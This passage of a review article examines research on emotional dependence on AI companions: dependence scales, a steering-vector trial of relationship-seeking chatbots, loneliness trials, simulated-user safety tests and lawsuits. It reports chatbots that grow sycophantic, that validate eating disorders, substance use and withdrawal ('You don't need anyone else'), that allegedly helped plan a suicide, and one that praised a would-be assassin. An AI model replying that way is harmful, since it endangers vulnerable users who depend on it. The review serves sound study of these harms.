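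*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that also covers moral consideration for the AI and that its developers tested on 1,259 people. The table compares these scales with the weekly questions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Its last column gives invented examples of people who could score fairly high on some items without being emotionally dependent.

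| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Who else might score high |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (11 items) | Preoccupation, loss of control, harm to daily life | A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT |
| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (20 items) | Emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment, romantic intimacy | Someone who enjoys a virtual romance but would cope without it |
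| AI Attachment Scale (15 items) | Emotional closeness, replacing human contact, moral regard | Someone who thinks people should treat AI with respect |
| Weekly questions in the Kirk trial (7 items) | Connection, feeling understood, disclosure, reliance, sadness when the week's conversations end | Someone who followed a useful tip about sleep |

Researchers often adapt dependence scales from ones about smartphones or social media. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales researchers develop themselves around addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with dependence on a useful tool.

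In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) found the same confusion in 37 studies. Some researchers used "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, others distinguished between them, and several defined neither. The studies' questions often didn't match their definitions, so the team re-sorted the studies by what they had actually measured. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, anxious attachment and a tendency to see the AI as human. But more than half the studies used students, and almost all were one-off surveys, which can't show what leads to dependence.

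Published rates of dependence are hard to interpret. Vasiliu cites a Chinese study in which 17% of adolescents were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe in which 33% showed addictive patterns. The Zimbabwean survey mostly covered academic use, so its figure is weak evidence of how many people need a chatbot for comfort.

### Addiction, attachment or neither?

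Addiction is a stronger claim than dependence. Vasiliu uses the term only for a persistent pattern that includes loss of control, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal and continued use despite harm. Neither of the two main psychiatric manuals lists a chatbot disorder, but both recognise gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization's manual recognises gaming disorder.

The best argument for using the word "addiction" comes from users who apply it to themselves. Researchers at the University of British Columbia compared 334 Reddit posts by people who believed or feared they were addicted to a chatbot against six components of behavioural addiction, such as conflict and relapse. Karen Shen, who led the work, says in UBC Science's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) that it is the first paper to "make a strong case for AI addiction". Some users couldn't stop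 thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and one had chest pain when not chatting, according to UBC News' article of the same title (2026). A psychiatric viewpoint, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, adds that chatbots share features with other addictive activities, including constant availability, quick and personal replies, and little risk of rejection.

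These Reddit posts show that some people suffer, but they can't establish a diagnosis. They also can't show how common the problem is, because the people who wrote them had already chosen the word "addicted".

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) presents a newer, opposing case, reporting on a critical review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but conclude that the studies establish neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement. Because the review covers only 12 studies, it mostly shows how thin the evidence is. It doesn't mean that the people in the Reddit posts are mistaken about their distress.

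Calling the problem an addiction could affect how it is treated. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed that he would replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and avoid the subject of love, rather than stop altogether, which would be the obvious advice for an addiction. He improved over the next ten days. One case can't prove that this works, but it suggests that the kind of relationship can matter as much as the time spent on it.

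*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* treats a strong bond as harmless in itself and defines the problem as a person's repeated inability to adapt when the relationship changes. This proposal has not yet been tested, but it would distinguish contented users from distressed ones better than a scale that counts closeness as a symptom.

### Signs of dependence in real conversations

People may not notice their own dependence, or may not admit it in a questionnaire. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for it in conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier study. They define reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which needn't be a problem. It becomes overreliance when it is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy.

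The team used 44 earlier papers to derive 14 behaviours that a reader can recognise in a chat, such as seeking comfort from the AI or letting it decide whether a feeling is justified. They also listed 35 kinds of harm that can arise from the relationship, including distress and loss of trust in one's own judgement. After removing transcripts that consisted only of storytelling, they had 114 conversations from 110 people. Three to five annotators read each conversation.

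At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and signs of harm appeared in 10.5%. The two most frequent behaviours were talking about one's private life and treating the AI as a companion with experiences of its own, as when one user asked the AI about its "life as a spy". People use companion apps for both, so these behaviours alone are weak evidence of dependence.

The rarer behaviours are more informative. In 16 of the 114 conversations (14%), the user depended on the AI for comfort. In five, the user expressed no need to talk to other people, and only one showed the user compulsively returning to the chat. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours.

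The harm figure could be too low, because a user may lose sleep or friends without telling the companion. It could also overstate the separate consequences of dependence, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment" themselves. Most of the conversations were also too short to show dependence developing. Among users whose chats had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours.

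Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available language models could recognise 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well, so an app could in principle watch for them. However, one message in five in each test set contained the behaviour being tested for. In real conversations, fewer than one message in ten contained any of the 14, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false.

### How Kirk and colleagues set the dose

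Researchers can use conversations and questionnaires to describe dependence, but not to show whether the chatbot's behaviour causes it. To test that, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model seeks a relationship while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They did this with a steering vector, which can make a chosen behaviour stronger or weaker.

As a language model reads a conversation, its layers turn the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which determine the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

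new activations = original activations + λ × *v*

Here *v* is the vector and λ is the dose. The team trained *v* on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely. At λ = 1, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1, its replies were cold and formal. At λ = 0, it behaved as usual.

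Written instructions would have been simpler than steering the model, but participants could have undone them by asking the chatbot to "act more like a tool". In simulations, such requests moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale and a strongly steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

As a side effect, the method raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, in tests over a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects of relationship-seeking may therefore come from the model's greater agreement with users, as in the experiments on warmth training. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers used Llama 3.1, an openly available model much weaker than today's best.

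The researchers randomly assigned the 2,028 British adults to one of five doses, from −1 to 1. They also randomized whether participants would talk about emotional and personal matters or debate UK policy, and whether the chatbot would have a memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who started the conversations, 1,820 reached the final session. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

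### Liking less, wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. A smoker may no longer enjoy cigarettes but still crave them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they measured by participants' weekly agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

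In the first conversation, participants rated chatbots at the two warm doses 11 points more engaging than those at the two cold doses, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, about half because people tired of the warm chatbots and half because they grew fonder of the cold ones. Participants never found the warm chatbots clearly more helpful.

Separation distress was 6 points higher on average with the warm chatbots. It rose by about 2 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster at higher doses. People's sense that the chatbot understood them was 10 points higher with the warm versions, but it fell from week to week. In a good friendship, people usually come to understand each other better even as the novelty fades.

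The rise in sadness may also reflect how people feel when any pleasant routine ends, since most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. But it is harder to dismiss because, after a month with a warm chatbot, people were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. A single conversation had no clear effect on this inclination a month later.

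Appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because exaggerated affection from a machine puts people off. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, so a company that made such a model moderately warmer would move it towards the dose at which attachment was strongest.

### What emotional talk and memory added

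The topic of conversation had a stronger effect on reliance than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed emotional matters scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, while the difference between warm and cold chatbots was about 3 points. The gap between topics grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of this gap may come from the question used to measure reliance, since it is easier to act on a chatbot's advice about a quarrel than on its view of transport policy.

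Giving the chatbot memory didn't make it more appealing or improve mental health, and it had almost no effect on attachment, although participants clearly noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, they rated the version with memory 84 out of 100 and the version without it 33. Participants also rated the warm chatbots 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, even when neither had memory. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of personal knowledge.

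This is reassuring about memory over a month of short conversations, but a user who has confided in Replika for three years has far more to lose. Memory did slightly change how people saw AI. Participants whose chatbot had a memory rated it 3 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, and rated AI assistants in general as 4.5 points more conscious.

### No lasting benefit

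Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month, and found no detectable difference between the warm and cold chatbots. Warm conversations improved people's mood immediately afterwards by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the four weeks.

Those who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, far too small for one person to notice. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. This suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm, but participants weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

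### How many people showed the split?

Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot and separation distress (sadness about conversations ending) rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but felt less distress. The remaining 23% liked it less but felt more distress, which the team treats as a sign that dependence may be forming.

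The classification that put 23% of people in this group uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness would be enough to include someone. Sadness also rose for most people in the last week, which would have made the group larger. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people became dependent.

The comparison between conditions is more useful. The researchers express it as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected:

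number needed to harm = 1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

Dividing 1 by the number gives the difference in risk.

| Comparison | Number needed to harm | Extra people with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot instead of a cold one | 23 | 4.3 percentage points |
| Emotional talk instead of policy debate | 23 | 4.3 percentage points |
| Warm chatbot and emotional talk instead of cold chatbot and policy debate | 11 | 9.1 percentage points |

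The odds ratio for the last comparison implies that the pattern appeared in roughly 27% of one group and 18% of the other. That combination is the closest to what a companion app offers and also has the strongest statistical evidence. The result for warmth alone is less secure, because the team tested only for an increase, and a test that also allowed for a decrease would have given a borderline result.

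### Saying goodbye

At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose whether to say goodbye. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time without earning them more. 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress scores averaged 66, compared with 36 among those who didn't. Some may have done so out of politeness, but participants who had talked to the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as those who had talked to it once.

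Unexpectedly, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other settings, including the moderately cold one. The researchers didn't establish why, but a curt answer may feel like a snub to someone who has just said goodbye. A company can therefore avoid the manipulative goodbyes of some companion apps without making its characters cold.

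### When people choose how much to talk

Everyone in the British trial followed the same schedule, so it couldn't show what happens when people talk to a chatbot as much as they like. The MIT group's trial with OpenAI comes closer, because participants could use ChatGPT for longer than the required minimum. The 981 participants were asked to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Shi, Fang and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, describe nine groups in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). The trial randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic.

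None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever condition they were in.

The trial doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely and dependent, because it randomly assigned the topic and the voice but not the number of minutes. Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week. That person may feel lonelier, see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT late into the night. Heavy use and loneliness would then rise together even if the chatbot caused neither. Adjusting for participants' answers on the first day helps account for differences that already existed, but not for a later breakup.

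The chatbot may still have made things worse. Researchers could test this by asking a randomly chosen half of heavy users to use it less and comparing them with the other half.

The lack of an effect from the assigned conditions also needs careful interpretation. Each of the nine groups had only about 109 people, so the MIT trial could have missed small effects. Its result also doesn't contradict the British trial, which varied how strongly the model sought a relationship, whereas the MIT trial varied how people communicated with the model. Both trials varied the topic, but they measured different outcomes. The British trial measured whether people wished to discuss a problem with an AI between sessions, which is a much milder state than the emotional dependence measured in the MIT trial and easier for a month of conversation to change.

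### How routine use changes whom people turn to

A person can get used to confiding in a chatbot without looking for a companion. Someone might ask ChatGPT to improve an angry email, mention that a colleague has been cruel, and receive sympathy along with the corrections. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people often start this way, and that each good experience makes them more likely to choose AI the next time, a process they call path dependence.

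Their main evidence comes from the MIT trial. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and, separately, whether they would choose to do so with a human, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
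| No set topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

In the personal group, the share choosing AI rose by almost 12 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by about 10, though far more people still chose a human than AI. The share choosing AI also clearly rose when people could talk about anything, which is closest to everyday use. The assigned topic didn't measurably change emotional dependence, but it changed whom people said they would turn to.

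The groups already differed at the start, when 32% of the personal group and 20% of the impersonal group chose AI, a larger gap than chance would normally produce. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but it still makes the exact size of the effect less certain. They also asked only about preferences, and only up to the end of the month, so they don't know whether anyone called a friend less often or whether the change lasted.

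In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues tested how people respond when they don't get the conversation partner they want. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner, regardless of that choice, for a five-minute text conversation. People who had wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation most highly. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI generally rated the conversation no higher than people who talked to a human did, although they were somewhat more satisfied. In an automated check, the AI was rated equally empathetic whichever partner people had wanted, so their expectations probably explain the difference.

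Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether people had originally wanted the AI or a human. So a conversation can change people's preference even if they didn't choose whom they talked to.

But the five-minute AI conversations were responsible for only a small part of that gap. Based on the group sizes in the paper, 67.7% of those assigned to the AI had already preferred one, so that share rose by just over 2 percentage points. Among those assigned to talk to a sympathetic person for five minutes, the share preferring AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. Many of them found the stranger less judgmental than they had feared.

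## Effects on loneliness, well-being and people in crisis

A growing preference for confiding in AI would matter less if chatbots eased loneliness as well as people do. Loneliness is the distress of having less contact, or less close contact, than one wants. Researchers usually measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which includes statements such as "I feel left out". Users tend to score as less lonely right after talking to a companion app, but the evidence for a benefit after weeks or months is much weaker.

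### Relief after one conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran several experiments with an earlier version of Jessie, the companion used in the experiments on goodbyes. In one, participants spent 15 minutes either talking to Jessie, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to Jessie but believed it was a person. The table shows each group's average loneliness on a 100-point scale.

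| Activity | Participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points after a conversation with either the AI companion Jessie or a person, a small effect (*d* of about 0.25). It fell by 3 points after watching YouTube, which could have been chance. The researchers conclude that a companion relieves loneliness "on par only with interacting with another person", but with about 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed a difference between the two. The other person was also a stranger from the same online work site. About half of the 601 recruits were excluded for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one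 confusing question, but the results held when they were included.

A later experiment with 1,381 people helps explain the relief. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a talk with Jessie and by 2.1 points after a talk with a formal assistant built on the same model. It didn't fall after a session with a chatbot that could only help with grammar, unit conversion and simple arithmetic. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie and 25 with the assistant, and feeling heard explained more of the difference in relief than the chatbots' conversational skill did. The third chatbot is a weak comparison because it may annoy people who want to talk. The formal assistant is a fairer one, and loneliness still fell more with Jessie.

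In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions. In the chatbot group 23% dropped out, and in the control group 14% did, which left 314 and 362 people. Loneliness was 5.9 points lower after the daily conversation than before it (*d* = 0.20), and clearly lower than in the control group on four of the seven days.

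This relief showed little sign of accumulating. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 points a day without it. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions themselves as caring. The experiment is good evidence that each conversation with a companion brings some relief, but much weaker evidence that a week of conversations leaves someone less lonely when they are not using the app.

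*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes a widely reported experiment in which 167 university students read a scenario and imagined talking to a chatbot with high or low emotional intelligence. Those who imagined the more empathetic chatbot reported better psychological well-being but worse social well-being. In a second experiment with 350 students, some watched a video and imagined the chatbot sitting in their room, which strengthened both effects. None of the students talked to a chatbot, and their friendships could not have changed in the time it takes to read a scenario, so the results reflect students' expectations of companions rather than the companions' actual effects.

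### Two to four weeks

Longer trials have had less favourable results. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a fellow student they didn't know, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a single sentence about their day. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam's users ended up as lonely as those who wrote one sentence.

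UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) notes that students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than others felt after writing in the journal. Sam's messages also showed more empathy than the human partners' did. But its users expressed much less empathy in return, and the researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also become a real friend, and a third of those with a human partner exchanged contact details. The human pairs had an advantage over Sam, however, because they had met briefly in the laboratory. Also, few of the students were very lonely to begin with.

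Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could miss a small benefit or harm. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their social lives more, but the researchers did not randomize that perception, so it may not have caused the difference.

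In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, even though they rated their conversations as more pleasant.

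The trial had more than 12,000 participants, enough to detect changes too small for anyone to notice, so its result is better evidence that the effect was negative than that it was large. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", but thinking about one's problems every day might do the same without a chatbot. The control group had no comparable task, such as a daily journal, so the trial can't show whether the AI or the daily reflection caused the effect. The trial also tested the effect of telling people to confide in AI, which may differ from the effect of conversations they choose to have.

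The British and MIT trials found no clear effect on loneliness, but they mainly compared different chatbots or kinds of conversation with each other. The French trial compared daily AI conversations with people's normal lives, which is closer to the choice people face when deciding whether to download an app.

### Following people for a year

No randomised trial has followed companion users for a year, so the longer-term evidence comes from surveys and online posts. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) describes four surveys of adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, taken four months apart. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 people who answered at least once completed all four. In each survey, 26 to 30% of respondents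 had used a chatbot socially, which included asking it for advice on life decisions.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those whose social use had increased tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. These findings, which rest on a single question about isolation, suggest that isolation and social chatbot use reinforce each other. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected.

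The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. The broader measure is also more stable, so it may change too slowly to show an effect within four months. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as breakups and moving house, but other changes, such as an illness, could still increase both loneliness and chatbot use. They describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

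Two studies examine companion apps more directly by studying Character.AI users. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 American users once, and 237 of them also donated their chats. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

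People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. This difference (a coefficient of −0.48) was about as large as that between single users and those with a partner (−0.47). The difference in well-being between companionship users and others was larger among those who used the app intensively or confided more in it, but this was clear only when the researchers relied on users' stated reasons for using the app. Intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being (0.27), so using an app often is not in itself a sign of unhappiness, though using it mainly for companionship may be. Because each person answered only once, unhappiness could have led people to use the app for companionship rather than resulted from it.

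People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use the app for company, but doing so didn't seem to protect them from the lower well-being that usually comes with a small social circle. In the paper's figures, intensive use was more strongly linked to higher well-being among people with few close contacts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own summary, contradicts this by linking intensive use among people with small networks to poor well-being.

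In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same group surveyed 1,182 users and contacted them again after an average of 12 months. Only 439 answered the second survey. The other 62.9% dropped out, mostly because they had left the site where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used the app less intensively. The researchers corrected for such differences but couldn't correct for any they hadn't measured.

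How much people used the app at the start didn't directly predict their well-being a year later. It did predict how much they used it a year later, which in turn went with slightly lower well-being. The researchers propose that companions take up time people would otherwise spend with others. In their model, the size of this path is the product of its two steps:

effect through time with people = (link from chatbot use to time with people) × (link from time with people to well-being)

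For intensity of use, the first link was −0.17 and the second about 0.14, which multiply to about −0.02. If one user's intensity is one standard deviation above another's, this path accounts for a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for either of them to notice.

The model also does not establish the direction of the path. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured the chatbot use and well-being it was supposed to link. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and then open the app more often, which would produce much the same figures. A study that measured all three at several points could show which tends to change first.

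Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. They compared what Replika users wrote in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched these users with similar people who posted about general chatbots, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or not about AI at all. They then calculated a "difference in differences":

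effect = (change among Replika users) − (change in the comparison group)

As an invented example, suppose the share of posts showing signs of loneliness rises from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the comparison group. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points, because 1 point of the 3-point rise would have happened anyway.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users. Their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups, and also expressed more grief and discussed relationships more. In 18 interviews, users said they found it comforting to be able to say anything and could practise difficult conversations, but they also described withdrawing from other people.

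The method controls for differences that stay the same over the two years, but not for events that coincided with people starting to use Replika. Many of those interviewed had turned to a companion after a bereavement or breakup, which would make their posts sadder with or without an app. The researchers also dated the start of use from a person's first post in a Replika forum, by which time they may have had the app for months. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, near the start of the period studied, which upset many of the people who posted in Replika forums. These problems make the study's causal claim doubtful, although Aalto University presents the work as one of the first long-term causal studies of companions.

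### People whom the averages hide

An average effect near zero can hide benefits to some people and harm to others. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for such groups in a survey of 467 American and British adults who talked to AI socially, three quarters of them with a general assistant. They sorted respondents by how useful and enriching they found the AI, how close to it and in tune with it they felt, and how capable of feeling they thought it was. The five resulting profiles ranged from people who treated the AI purely as a tool to a strongly bonded group (6.5% of the sample).

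The bonded group was the least lonely, averaging 2.6 on the loneliness scale, compared with 3.5 for the whole sample. The group that treated AI as a tool was the loneliest, at 4.1. Members of the bonded group also felt much more strongly that the AI met their need for closeness, but most weren't convinced that it had feelings. These results count against the common view that strongly attached users are lonely people who have mistaken a program for a person.

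However, the bonded group contained only about 30 people, and the profiles explained just 4% of the differences in loneliness. Because the survey was taken only once, it is also unclear whether a close bond eased these people's loneliness or whether people who already have good relationships find it easier to enjoy one more. Surveys such as Gallup's have found that young people who use AI for company are lonelier, so the result may not hold for other groups.

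### How companions respond to users at risk

Averages also give little information about the few users in serious danger. Brigham and colleagues left suicidal thoughts out of their test of companion apps for ethical reasons. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) avoided this problem in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* by having a language model play the users.

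The researchers wrote nine characters with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the views of an "incel", a man who blames women for his lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions. Each character had a paid Replika account with a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend and spent the first 40 exchanges getting acquainted with it. The character then raised risky subjects in conversations of up to 15 turns. A second program checked each message to keep the character consistent, and GPT-5 judged whether Replika's reply was harmful.

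Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate depended heavily on the situation.

| Simulated user and situation | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder (four situations) | 44 to 63% |
| Post-traumatic stress: substance use | 56% |
| Depression: withdrawing from other people | 47% |
| Incel: violent fantasy | 31% |
| Depression: wishing to be dead, without a plan | 6% |
| Depression: active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
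| Anxiety (four situations) | 0% |

Replika did best when the danger was most obvious and much worse when the user described a harmful habit as self-discipline or a way of coping. When a depressed character was withdrawing from people, Replika wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." About 91% of its replies supported or echoed the user, and only 1.4% refused something or set a limit. When a character said they intended to do something risky, 66% of the replies were harmful. This sycophancy is especially dangerous because the same warm reply that comforts someone after a bad day can endorse a plan to hurt themselves.

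None of the replies to active suicidal thoughts were harmful, but the percentages imply only about 32 replies per situation, so this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. A harmless reply may also fail to get the person any help.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, where 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful. These figures aren't estimates of how often real users get harmful replies, since the researchers chose characters and subjects likely to produce them. GPT-5's labels also matched a human's in only 87% of the 250 cases the researchers checked. When about 15% of replies are harmful, errors in 13% of the labels could change the total considerably. The contrast between situations is harder to explain by labelling errors, so a test with only explicit statements about suicide would have missed most of the harmful replies.

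### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

Families have blamed chatbots for several deaths and other harms. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI had designed its app to make children dependent, and that a character had drawn her son into a romantic and sexual relationship. Two months later, two families in Texas alleged that the app had exposed a young girl to sexual content, and that a character had told a 17-year-old it could understand why children kill parents who limit their screen time.

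In May 2025, the judge in Florida ruled that most of Garcia's claims were strong enough to continue. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also accepted that the app could count as a product, so its makers could be liable for a defective design. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They didn't publish the terms, and no jury decided whether the app had caused a death.

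States have also sued Character.AI. Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint in January 2026, alleging that the company had exposed minors to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Pennsylvania sued in May over the chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October could affect private and state cases differently, because a bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits but often lets states continue to enforce their laws.

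Makers of general assistants face similar claims. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next.

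A legal complaint includes only the parts of a long record that one side chose. The chats can still be strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote and whether its safeguards worked. A company can be at fault for a dangerous reply even if nobody can show that the reply changed what happened.

### Delusions

A chatbot that agrees readily, remembers earlier conversations and is available all night could plausibly strengthen a delusion, which is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more complaints against OpenAI in California. Four were about people who had died by suicide, and the other three came from people who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions or caused a mental breakdown.

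The clearest case involving a companion app dates from Christmas Day 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years and accepted that he had been psychotic at the time of the offence. The messages show that the companion encouraged him, but not that it gave him the idea. He had already tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family before he created it.

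In most reports of delusions among chatbot users, it is hard to tell whether heavy use began before the illness. People who are becoming psychotic often sleep less and may spend the extra waking hours writing to a chatbot, so heavy use can be an early symptom, a cause or both. Individual cases can show that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, but not how often this happens or how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

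Company data have a similar limit. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is around 560,000 people, but some of them would have had these symptoms without ChatGPT. To find out whether chatbot use contributes to the symptoms, researchers would need to follow people at risk of psychosis and compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who use them little. Juneja and Lomidze's simulated users didn't include anyone with delusions, so their results can't answer this question either.

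### Deaths and reported rescues

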